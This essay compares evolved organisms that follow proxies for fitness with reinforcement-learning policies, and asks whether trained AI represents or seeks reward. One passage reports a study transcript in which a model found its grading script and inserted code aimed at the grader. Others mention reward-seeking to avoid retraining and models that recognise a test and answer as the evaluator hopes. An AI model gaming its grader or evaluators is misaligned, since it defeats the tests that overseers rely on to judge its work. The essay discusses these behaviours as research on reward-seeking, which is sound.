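# Evolved organisms that do not represent fitness, and what they show about reward in trained AI

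## Fitness, reward and what it means to represent them

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their carriers leave more descendants than other members of the population. In reinforcement learning, an artificial system acts, a scoring process assigns each act a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring acts more likely. Each process has a selection criterion, a quantity that determines which variants it keeps or strengthens. The criterion is fitness in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning.

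Organisms often act almost as if they had calculated which behaviour would most increase their fitness, although they respond only to food, warmth, chemicals or potential mates. Some AI researchers take this as evidence that a system trained on reward need not represent reward or pursue it. Others object that natural selection differs too much from neural network training to support this conclusion. A third group expects capable systems to end up pursuing reward regardless of what is true of organisms. These groups disagree partly about facts and partly because "maximises fitness" can mean at least four different things.

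### Fitness, adaptation and proxy in one bird

The long-tailed tit is an insect-eating bird of seven or eight grams. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (Morinay, Woodward and colleagues, 2025) reviews thirty years of research on it, most of it in one valley in Sheffield. Every bird tries to breed each spring, and predators destroy most of the nests. Pairs that lose a nest early build another, but those that lose one after early May stop breeding for the year. About a quarter of these failed breeders then feed chicks at another pair's nest.

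Fitness is the expected contribution of a trait's carriers to later generations. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* defines it as a ratio: if N₀ individuals with the trait leave N₁ descendants on average, the fitness of the trait is N₁/N₀. If 100 carriers leave 120 descendants on average, the trait's fitness is 1.2. *Evolvability* explains that if fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually had, "fitter organisms leave more offspring" would be true by definition. Because fitness is an expectation, a healthy tit can have high fitness even if a weasel happens to catch it in its first spring, before it has any young.

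By this measure, the helpers' behaviour is hard to explain. Helping lowers their chance of survival, and the Sheffield researchers detected no benefit to their own reproduction. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, explains why they help. To calculate it, *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) starts with an individual's own fitness, subtracts whatever its social partners' actions contributed to it, and adds the effects of the individual's actions on those partners' fitness, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance two animals are to share genes; it is about one half for full siblings and zero for strangers. Helping that lowers the helper's own fitness can therefore spread when rb > c, where b is the increase in the recipient's fitness and c is the decrease in the helper's.

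In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) estimate that one extra helper raises a male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. With 8.9 fledglings to a brood, 53% of them male, that makes 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062, or about 0.29 additional male recruits (95% interval 0.11 to 0.53). Weighting this by helpers' average relatedness to the brood, which is only 0.16, reduces the benefit to about 0.05. They still found that the benefits of helping outweighed the costs.

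Helping is therefore a good candidate for an adaptation, a trait that spread because its effects raised fitness in past environments. Gardner writes the action of natural selection on any heritable character in one line:

Δ E(g) = cov(w, g)

Here g is the heritable part of the character (say, a tendency to help), E(g) is its average in the population, and Δ is the change that selection makes in that average over one generation. An individual's relative fitness is w, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of g also tend to have higher w. Where relatives interact, inclusive fitness can replace w. A biologist computes w by comparing individuals across a population, and the equation can hold without a bird containing a copy of w.

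Hatchwell and colleagues report that long-tailed tits recognise kin by calls they learn while growing up. The birds have no access to one another's genes, so the call serves as a proxy, meaning something a system detects or pursues that went together with the selection criterion while the system was being shaped. The proxy is good but far from perfect. Of 181 helpers in one analysis, 30% were helping unrelated pairs, from which they had nothing to gain by the researchers' own accounting. These birds may have mistaken the pairs for kin, but Morinay and colleagues caution that too little is known about how reliable the birds' cues are.

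### Policy, reward and REINFORCE

In reinforcement learning, the trained system is called a policy. Formally, a policy is a rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next word or part of a word. The reward comes from a grader, which scores what the model produces. The grader might be a program that runs tests on the model's code or a second model that rates its answers.

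Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The ancestor of the family is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for small neural networks. In current notation the update after one action is

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and Δθ for the change made to them.
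- α is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step.
- R is the reward that followed the action.
- b is the baseline, often a running average of recent rewards. It must not depend on the action just taken.
- ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more probable in situation s. (∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.)

Training adjusts the parameters to make an action more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

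Williams's simplest case can be worked by hand. Suppose a single unit steers a toy car left or right when a lamp is lit. The lit lamp is the input, x = 1. The unit has one weight, now at 0, which gives a probability p = 0.5 of turning left. For such a unit the formula reduces to α(R − b)(y − p)x, where y is 1 if the car turned left and 0 if it turned right. Take α = 0.1 and b = 0.5. If the car turns left and the reward is 1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 and the probability of a left turn goes from 0.5 to about 0.506. If the reward is 0 instead, the probability drops to about 0.494. Training consists of very many such small changes. Williams proved that on average they go in a direction that increases expected reward, though the algorithm never computes an estimate of that direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the version for language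 models, which sums the same kind of term over the steps of a whole output.

The place of R in the formula matters for everything that follows. R multiplies the update. It is not among the things the policy takes in when it chooses: the unit in the example computes its turn from the lamp and its weight, and the reward arrives afterwards and changes the weight. Switch the reward off once training is over and the car steers exactly as before. There is a formal likeness here to Gardner's equation. Averaged over the policy's own actions, ∇log π(a|s) is zero, so the average REINFORCE update is α times the covariance of reward with that term, much as the change in g is the covariance of fitness with g. (This is a likeness between two equations. Whether the two processes are alike in the respects that matter is another question.)

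Reward need not be an input to the policy, but it can be one. A designer can feed past rewards to the policy as part of s. A language model can also come across its grader during a task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes a hand-picked transcript in which a model found the grading script among its files and added a pattern to its code that was irrelevant to the task, because the script checked for it. An estimate of future reward differs from a representation of the reward process, since a forecast of 0.7 for some situation need not contain any information about what issues the reward or why.

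Policies also learn proxies. In a much-cited case, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. With this example, the two sides of the analogy correspond as follows.

| | Natural selection | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What is shaped | Heritable traits in a population, and through them bodies and brains | Parameters θ, and through them the policy |
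| What shapes it | Differences in reproduction between carriers of different variants | Updates after scored actions |
| Selection criterion | Fitness, or inclusive fitness where relatives interact | Reward |
| Proxy (example) | Calls learned in the nest | The right-hand end of the level |

The biological counterpart of the policy is deliberately left open in the first row. Candidates include the genome and the brain, which also changes through learning within a lifetime. Critics of the analogy emphasize this choice.

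### Obtaining, maximising, representing, valuing

Let X be fitness or reward. The weakest claim is that a system obtains much of X. This claim covers only the system's results, not how it gets them or whether it would keep getting them in other environments. The coin agent, for example, obtained plenty of reward in training.

A system behaves as if it were maximising X when its behaviour shifts with circumstances in the way that keeps X high. Gardner holds that organisms appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness, but not that they achieve the maximum, which is plainly false. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* attaches the condition that the separate effects on fitness simply add up. Biologists work out what an ideally fit organism would do, compare it with the real one, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that they have left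 out something about the animal's biology. The long-tailed tit does well in this comparison. Its switch from re-nesting to helping is consistent with the decline in breeding success over the season, with the birds switching when helping can be expected to add more to their fitness than another late brood would. A bird could do this just by responding to the date.

Most of the confusion concerns the third claim, that a system represents X. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word into three levels. On the loosest usage, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement. A more demanding usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals and stored in a form that other parts of the system could use. Researchers often test for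 this by training a simple decoder to read the information from the internal states. On the strictest usage, the state must have a causal effect on behaviour. A decoder cannot establish this, because information can be readable from a network's internal states without affecting what the network does.

In the loosest sense, a state represents whatever it correlates with, and organisms do represent fitness. A tit's response to a familiar call, for example, correlates with relatedness, which bears on inclusive fitness. Nearly all policies must likewise represent reward in this sense, since their internal activity correlates with it. The claim that organisms do not represent fitness is interesting only in a strict sense. From here on, to represent the criterion, a system must have an internal state that stands for fitness or reward, keeps tracking it when proxies stop correlating with it, and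 guides behaviour.

The middle condition is close to one that philosophers disagree about. Harding (2023) proposed that a network represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, on the ground that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. The third criterion seems worth keeping for fitness and reward. Suppose a tit responds to an unrelated bird's call as though it were a brother's. The tit's internal state is mistaken if it means "brother", but not if it means "call of this type". Without some notion of error, we can't say which of the two it means.

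Finally, valuing X means pursuing it as an end. A population geneticist represents fitness in her work without trying to raise her own. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, which falls between representing and valuing. A reward-seeker represents its grader, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. It may seek reward for its own sake (which they call terminal reward-seeking) or as a means, for instance to avoid being retrained (instrumental reward-seeking). They point out that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker with mistaken beliefs about its grader may earn little.

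### The dissociation test

As long as a proxy and the criterion occur together, a system that follows one behaves exactly like a system that follows the other. To find out which one a system follows, experimenters can present one without the other. Baker and colleagues describe the classic version of this test, in which experimenters replaced worms with cardboard cutouts that had only the general shape and movement of worms. Frogs hunted the cutouts just the same, which suggests that their prey capture depends on features that cardboard and worms share, rather than on whether the object is edible.

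The test is better at ruling out proxies than at showing that a system tracks the criterion itself. Long-tailed tits usually help close to home, where relatives also tend to live, so their preference for kin could be a side effect of distance. When researchers gave failed breeders a choice between a nest of kin and a nest of non-kin at equal distances, the birds favoured kin, so distance can't be the full explanation. But the birds may have been responding to calls rather than to relatedness itself, because relatives in this experiment still had similar calls. To separate calls from relatedness, researchers would have to move chicks between nests, let them grow up with another family's calls, and see whom they helped later. Each experiment of this kind rules out one proxy, and a system whose behaviour matches the criterion may still be following another that nobody has yet separated from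 it.

The separation is easy with the coin agent, because the coin can be moved away from the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, the agent still ran right. For a language model, the quantities to separate are what its developers or users want and what its grader rewards, and these mostly agree in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They train two copies of the same model further on invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, and the other implies the opposite. They then give both copies the same task. The more the copies' behaviour differs in line with what their documents imply is rewarded, the more the model counts as reward-seeking.

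Unusual test conditions can make results misleading for both animals and models. Baker and colleagues note that the inference about frogs fails if cardboard triggers a different mechanism from the one that real worms trigger. With language models, a further problem is that a capable model may recognise the experiment. If the prompt states what the grader prefers, the model may suspect a trap and give the answer it thinks the evaluator hopes for. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues use training to instil the belief about what the grader prefers. They also do not label a model a reward-seeker in all settings, since the same model may follow rough rules about what pleases users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a coding task resembles the ones it was trained on.

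## How organisms come near the fitness optimum by tracking other things

A long-tailed tit in a Sheffield valley responds to calls, dates and distances that are hard to separate. Simpler cases show more clearly how an organism can behave almost as fitness favours without representing fitness. Biologists know roughly what a warm-blooded animal, a swimming bacterium and an egg-laying wasp detect and how they respond. The remaining question is why these responses should promote fitness.

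### Holding a set point

Suppose that an animal's fitness w depends on its body temperature T in this way:

w(T) = exp(−(T − T*)²/8)

Here T* is the best temperature, 37 °C, and fitness is scaled to a maximum of 1. The exact function is only an illustration. The animal has a set point, the temperature at which it neither warms nor cools itself, and nerve cells that respond to warmth. It shivers or moves into the sun when it is below the set point, and sweats, pants or looks for shade when it is above. If the set point is 37 °C, the animal stays at 37 °C and its fitness is 1.

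The loop consists of a temperature reading, a set point and a few responses, and does not include w. The link between 37 and fitness comes from the animal's ancestry. Animals that inherited a set point of 35 or 39 had a fitness of exp(−4/8), or about 0.61, so they left fewer descendants. The rule does not have to be exact, because the fitness curve is nearly flat at the top, and an error of half a degree lowers fitness by only about 3%.

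If the best temperature rises to 39 while the set point stays at 37, fitness drops to 0.61. The regulator still holds the body at 37, and no part of it detects the drop in fitness.

Infection can move the optimum in this way, since extra warmth slows some pathogens and speeds up some immune responses. Mammals respond with fever. Immune cells that meet fragments of bacteria release signalling proteins, which lead to prostaglandin E2 being made in the brain. Prostaglandin E2 raises the set point, and the animal shivers until it reaches 39°C. These chemical signals are another proxy, this time for infection, and the fever follows them rather than the optimum itself. Injecting fragments of dead bacteria gives an uninfected animal a fever, and aspirin, which blocks the production of prostaglandins, brings a fever down while the infection carries on.

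An unreliable proxy can still be worth having. If infection raises the optimal body temperature from 37°C to 39°C on one day in ten, an animal that always stays at 37°C scores 1 on healthy days and 0.61 on infected days, for an average of 0.96. If the animal instead runs a 39°C fever on 90% of infected days and 5% of healthy days, it is at the wrong temperature on 5.5% of all days, and its average rises to 0.98.

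The anthropologist Donald Symons notes in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that the animals with the highest fevers may well have fewer offspring than the rest, because they are the sickest. Counting offspring would then suggest that fever is harmful even if it is an adaptation against infection.

### Swimming uphill

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* follows a chemical gradient by comparing the present concentration with that of the recent past, because at about two micrometres long it is too short to usefully compare the concentrations at its two ends. The cell swims in a fairly straight run for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then starts a new run in a more or less random direction. When the concentration of an attractant has been rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts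 towards the source although it doesn't steer.

Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity makes tumbles more likely. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the activity falls at once. A slower process then attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which brings the activity back up. A stripped-down model of this has two lines:

a = a₀ + m − s

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

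- a is the enzyme's activity, and a₀ is its resting level.
- s is the concentration of the attractant, on the scale to which the receptors respond.
- m is the amount of tagging.
- k is the speed at which tagging adjusts.

Substituting the first line into the second gives dm/dt = k(s − m), so m follows s with a delay of about 1/k, which is a matter of seconds in *E. coli*. The tags therefore record the concentration a moment ago, and the activity is below its resting level whenever the present concentration is above that record. While s rises at a steady rate g, m trails it by g/k and the activity settles at a₀ − g/k, which keeps tumbles rare. Once the concentration stops changing, the activity returns to a₀, whatever the concentration is. Biologists call this return sensory adaptation, which is unrelated to evolutionary adaptation, and it lets the same machinery work in both thin and rich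 broth.

One could fairly say that m represents something even in a strict sense, because it carries information about the recent concentration and affects what the cell does. But it represents a concentration rather than fitness. Responding to that concentration promotes fitness because, where *E. coli* evolved, certain sugars and amino acids usually occurred alongside conditions in which cells grow and divide.

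In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), the biochemist Julius Adler distinguished bacteria's attraction to a chemical from their ability to metabolise it. He dipped a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of bacteria and counted how many swam in. Mutants that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and other mutants metabolised a chemical normally but were no longer attracted to it. Normal cells swam towards some chemicals that they could hardly metabolise, and were not attracted to some that they metabolised readily. Being able to metabolise a chemical was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction, and Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves.

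Later researchers found that *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to the state of the cell's energy supply. This tracks fitness more closely than sugar concentration does, since it depends on whether the cell is getting energy from its surroundings. It is still a proxy, because a cell can be full of energy in a place where a virus is about to kill it.

### Sons and daughters

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp whose larvae feed on the pupae of blowflies. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* (Cook, Boulton and colleagues, 2018) describes how it breeds. A mother lays 20 to 50 eggs in a pupa. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so she can control the sex of each egg. The sons cannot fly. They wait where they emerged and mate with the females that emerge around them, and the females then fly off to look for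 new hosts.

If only one mother has laid eggs in a patch, her sons compete with one another for their own sisters, and any son beyond the number needed to fertilise them is a waste of an egg. With more mothers, a son increasingly competes against other females' sons, and extra sons begin to pay. Hamilton, who later called this local mate competition, worked out in 1967 what share of sons no mother could improve on. Suppose n mothers lay equally many eggs, one of them lays a share x of sons, and the rest lay a share y. Count her return as her daughters plus the females with whom her sons mate, per egg laid:

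W = (1 − x) + x[(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]/[x + (n − 1)y]

The fraction is the number of females in the patch divided by the number of males, which is the average number of mates per son. If we set the derivative of W with respect to x to zero and require that x = y, so that no mother gains by deviating, we get x = (n − 1)/2n. This is 0.25 for two mothers, 0.40 for five and 0.45 for ten.

To check the case of two mothers, suppose each lays 100 eggs and one has 25 sons and 75 daughters. If the second mother does the same, she gets 75 daughters, and her sons father the offspring of half the 150 females, which adds 75 for a total of 150. If she has 50 sons instead, her total is 50 + (50/75) × 125, or about 133. With 10 sons, it is 90 + (10/35) × 165, or about 137.

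Inbreeding lowers these figures a little, because in wasps it makes daughters, but not sons, more closely related to their mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give Hamilton's corrected formula, which multiplies the old result by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). For two mothers that gives 3/14, or about 0.21.

Female *Nasonia* wasps adjust the sex ratio of their offspring by responding to cues, not by calculating the optimum. Cook and colleagues let 405 females lay eggs alone, in groups of five or in groups of ten, and the share of sons rose with group size. The cues include the presence of other females and hosts that already contain eggs. Keller (2004), in *Evolution*, calls such eggs a reliable cue to the degree of local mate competition. It is less clear how the cues change the sex ratio. Cook and colleagues examined the activity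 of 13,599 genes in the females' heads and found no significant differences between the groups, so they expect the explanation to lie in the nervous system.

The wasp does not adjust its sex ratio when it lacks a suitable cue. A female who has mated with her brother should lay an even larger share of daughters, because of the inbreeding. *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment* (Shuker, Reece and colleagues, 2004) found that females do not, apparently because they cannot tell a brother from any other male. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (Shuker and West, 2004) likewise traces some of the variation in *Nasonia* sex ratios to the information females have.

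Fig wasps are better documented. The mothers crawl into a fig and lay one egg per flower, and their offspring mate inside before the daughters leave. In many species, a mother lays most of her sons first and most of her daughters last. Suppose a fig has room for 180 eggs, divided equally among the mothers, and each mother lays 20 sons and then daughters until her space runs out. The last column of the table shows the proportion of sons this rule would produce.

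| Mothers | Hamilton's formula | Corrected for inbreeding | Sons-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (as few as will do) | 0 (as few as will do) | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

With up to three mothers, the usual number in many species, the rule comes very close to the optimum without the wasps having to count mothers. With five or ten, it is far off. Real fig wasps show signs of both the close fit and the failure. In seven of the species in Greeff and Kjellberg's review, two mothers together lay about as many sons each as a mother alone, but fewer daughters. At unnaturally high numbers of mothers, broods become mostly male. The experiments in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* also suggest that the share of sons rises because mothers interfere with each other.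 Interference is not the whole explanation, because in other species mothers lay more sons each when other mothers are present.

Greeff and Kjellberg think that biologists have exaggerated how well observed sex ratios fit Hamilton's prediction, a fit that older reviews called wonderful. Averaged over species, the share of sons is 0.015 below the prediction with two mothers and 0.043 below it with three. In one species, five mothers together produced 47% sons, which is above Hamilton's figure. The theory also concerns eggs, but most researchers count adults, and in some species up to half of the offspring die before they emerge.

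Errors of this size barely reduce a mother's fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that if the best number of sons is 45 out of 210, anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Most of the benefit comes from simply having more daughters than sons. In their model, a lone mother who lays 10% sons instead of 50% raises her fitness by 80%. As with body temperature, fitness changes little near the optimum, so a crude rule that lands in the right region achieves nearly the maximum.

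### Beetles on bottles

All three mechanisms depend on the proxy correlating with whatever made it worth following. The best-known case in which that correlation failed involves an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, which is golden brown and about four centimetres long. Males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females.

In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male beetles land on discarded beer bottles and try to mate with them. They then set out four bottles in the open and saw six males mount them (*Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz, 1983). The males stayed on until the researchers pulled them off. Ants attacked one male as he tried to mate. The bottles were brown and had a band of small bumps that reflected light much as the beetles' pitted wing cases do. A wine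 bottle of a different shade did not attract males.

Gwynne and Rentz call the bottles supernormal releasers, objects that set off an instinctive response more strongly than the natural object does. A male seems to search by a rule like "large, brown, shiny and dimpled", and before people began throwing bottles out of cars, a male following that rule would find females. Gwynne told Live Science, in the interview *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that the rule is loose because sperm takes little energy to produce. An occasional mistake therefore does a male little harm, whereas a choosier male might miss real females.

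Fig wasps fail in the same way when an experimenter keeps the cue but removes what it normally indicates. Greeff and Kjellberg describe two experiments in which a mother shared a fig with females that could not reproduce. Researchers cut off the companions' egg-laying organs in one experiment and sterilised them with radiation in the other. The mother's sons would compete only with one another for mates, so she should have produced as few sons as a lone mother does, but she produced more. *Ceratosolen galili* mothers also adjust their sex ratio in the company of another species, *C. arabicus*, whose sons never compete with theirs for mates.

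A single mistake proves little, because a beetle that did represent fitness might also mistake a bottle for a female, just as a person who wants money may accept a forged note. How the male behaves afterwards matters more. If his behaviour depended on his prospects of having offspring, evidence about those prospects ought to change it. Yet the males stayed on the bottle even though it didn't move, copulation failed and ants bit them. This doesn't rule out that some beetles have more than a short rule for recognising females, but such a rule explains everything that Gwynne and Rentz saw.

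### Executing adaptations

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued from cases like these that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. An organism carries out the responses that raised its ancestors' fitness, whether or not they raise its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses taste as an example in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences. People still like sugar and fat, which were scarce where human taste evolved but are now cheap and plentiful. He remarks that anyone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving.

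Symons's argument for the slogan is that an adaptation spread through its effects on ancestors, so selection can only have built mechanisms that respond to something those ancestors could detect. His example is sexual attraction. A man's ancestors did not perceive a woman's age directly. They perceived features of skin and face that correlated with age for long enough to matter. On this account, selection produced a detector of those features. Contraception has since changed how the features correlate with age and childbearing, but the detector works as before.

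A new environment can therefore reveal more about what an organism tracks than an old one. Symons calls such environments natural experiments, and they work like the dissociation test in the previous section. He suggests that researchers may learn more about human appetite from fast food, with its sugar, salt and fat, than from the diet of hunter-gatherers, in which sweetness and nourishment nearly always came together.

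The argument shows that selection had only detectable correlates of fitness to work with, so any internal state that tracks fitness would have to be built from them. It does not rule out such a state. A human being can learn what fitness is, estimate it from many cues and revise the estimate when a cue fails, as biologists do. But the cases show that organisms from bacteria to beetles do well without estimating fitness, and that people who have the concept seldom organise their lives around it.

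### Acting as if

Many biologists nevertheless describe animals as maximisers, and a theorem supports them. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) set out to justify the belief that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. He writes down an equation for how gene frequencies change, in the same family as the covariance equation of the previous section, and separately defines the decision problem of an imaginary individual trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. He then proves links between the two, including that if no feasible mutation can spread in the population, every individual is acting so as to maximise its inclusive fitness.

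The "as if" in Grafen's theorem refers to an imaginary decision-taker that starts with correct probabilities, updates them perfectly in the light of new information and picks the action with the best average result. Grafen does not claim that any animal contains such a reasoner. The maximum is also only over "feasible" options, meaning those that mutations could produce. A population of beetles whose eyes cannot distinguish bottles from females may therefore be at an optimum in this sense while its members die on bottles. The theorem is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's view because it describes where selection tends to end up, while their view is about what the resulting organism contains.

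Grafen states that, besides effects on fitness adding up, the fitness of a behaviour must not depend on how common it is. Wasp sex ratios break this condition, because the best share of sons for one mother depends on what other mothers lay. The proof therefore does not cover one of the best-known examples of optimal behaviour, which biologists have to analyse as a game.

The philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens examined what happens when effects do not add up. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, imagine organisms that meet in pairs and are either altruists or selfish. An altruist pays a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b. When two altruists meet, each receives an extra amount d, which is zero if effects simply add. The authors ask whether selection leads to the same behaviour as two rational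 players would choose if each wanted to maximise its own payoff plus r times its partner's, where r is relatedness. (This differs slightly from Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness, but when effects add it leads to the same choices.)

When d = 0, altruism spreads if rb > c, and rational players choose it under the same condition. When d ≠ 0, selection and rational choice can disagree, for example when r = 0.5, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 0.8.

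- A player whose partner is an altruist gets 4 − 3 + 0.8 = 1.8 for being an altruist too, and so does the partner. Her inclusive payoff is 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.7.
- If she is selfish instead, she gets 4 and her partner gets −3. Her inclusive payoff is 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.

Two altruists who cared about inclusive fitness would thus both stay altruists. But in the model, altruism spreads only if rb − c + d[r + p(1 − r)] is positive, where p is the proportion of altruists. With these numbers it is negative for every p (at p = 1, where it is largest, it is 2 − 3 + 0.8 = −0.2), so selection eliminates altruism.

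A different quantity, which Grafen proposed in 1979, does predict the outcome. It is r times what a player would get if her partner made the same choice as she does, plus (1 − r) times what she gets given her partner's actual choice. In the example, when the partner is an altruist, altruism scores 1.8 and selfishness scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the altruists would switch to selfishness, in line with selection. Okasha and Martens leave open whether this quantity works in more complicated models.

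Their result on the simple additive case may matter more for the question of representation. Even there, organisms behave as if they were maximising either inclusive fitness or Grafen's 1979 quantity, because both predict exactly the same choices. An observer who knows only the choices cannot tell which of the two the organism "wants". Behaving as if it were maximising inclusive fitness therefore cannot establish that an organism represents inclusive fitness in particular.

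### What a good regulator has to model

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This might seem to imply that an animal that achieves high fitness through regulation must contain a model of fitness.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. As formally stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it concerns regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest of these must model the system they regulate, in the sense of being a homomorphic image of it, which is roughly a simplified copy that changes in step with it. Predictability does not depend on which outcome occurs, so a regulator that reliably held an animal's body at a lethal 45 °C would be as good by this measure as one that held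 it at 37 °C.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved the claim only for good regulators without needless complexity. Virgo and colleagues replace it with a theorem that covers all good regulators but uses a weaker idea of a model. An observer first chooses a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of states lies inside the good set and the dynamics never lead out of that collection. The theorem is that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it receives new sensor readings.

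A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose the good set is all room temperatures from 19 to 25 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on below 20 and off above 24, and the room warms or cools by at most a degree between readings. The temperature is then always between 19 and 24 when the heater is on, and between 20 and 25 when it is off. The observer can read each state as the belief that the temperature is in the corresponding range. Each change of state is consistent with the latest reading.

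These beliefs are about the room. The goal of keeping it between 19 and 25 comes from whoever picked the good set, and Virgo and colleagues say they do not expect the goal to be a physical property of the system. They suggest that, for an organism, the good set may be a fiction that stands in for a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history. The same could fairly be said of w in the temperature example.

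The model can also be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop because it succeeds at holding a door open, but a doorstop has only one state and so one unchanging belief. At the other extreme is a detective, whose state changes with every clue. Organisms that cope with many changing conditions are presumably closer to the detective and need rich models of the world, but the theorem gives no reason to think they model fitness.

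### Pleasure as a common currency

Pleasure is the most serious biological candidate for an internal stand-in for fitness. An animal that is both hungry and cold has to weigh food against warmth when it can't pursue both at once. David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in the 1970s that an animal must compare competing motives on a common scale before it can act. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed in *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992) that pleasure is this scale. On his view, animals act to get the most pleasure and the least displeasure, and this roughly serves their fitness because selection shaped what feels pleasant.

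Cabanac had some evidence from his earlier finding that the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on the state of the body. Cool water on the hand, for example, is pleasant to an overheated person and unpleasant to a chilled one. He and Márta Balaskó also gave iguanas ordinary food in a warm shelter and put a tastier bait at the cold end of the enclosure. The lizards went for the bait when the cold was mild but stopped when it was severe, as though they compared taste and warmth on a single scale.

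If he is right, pleasure differs greatly from a set point or a count of methyl groups. It combines many proxies into one quantity that guides behaviour, and its function is arguably to estimate an option's value for fitness. Pleasure then seems close to meeting two of the three conditions for representing the criterion. The third is that the state keeps tracking fitness when the proxies no longer do.

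Pleasure can be a poor guide to fitness. Saccharin is pleasant but has no calories. Symons cites an account of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours, and walk back. The appeal of these drugs did not track fitness, since smoking damaged their health and was associated with having fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives.

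Pleasure is open to correction, so a defender of the common currency can argue that it is an estimate even when it is wrong. But the correction also relies on proxies, such as nausea, pain and hunger, because an animal never observes its expected number of descendants. Food that is followed by nausea, for example, soon stops tasting good. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea, and they later tended to refuse it, although the ice cream had done them no harm.

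Some animals do not choose as if they had a single scale. Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees, choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar, preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. No single ranking of the flowers can produce these preferences. Where choices are more consistent, as with the iguanas, a common currency is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ranking could also result from hunger and cold inhibiting each other directly, without being combined into a separate quantity.

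## The view that trained policies likewise need not represent reward

Natural selection favoured traits that raised fitness, yet it produced organisms that do not represent fitness, such as bacteria that follow sugar and beetles that follow shiny brown surfaces. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning likewise does not guarantee a policy that pursues reward. He was disputing the belief that, because training selects for high reward, a sufficiently intelligent policy will try to maximise its reward. He says he held this belief himself while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

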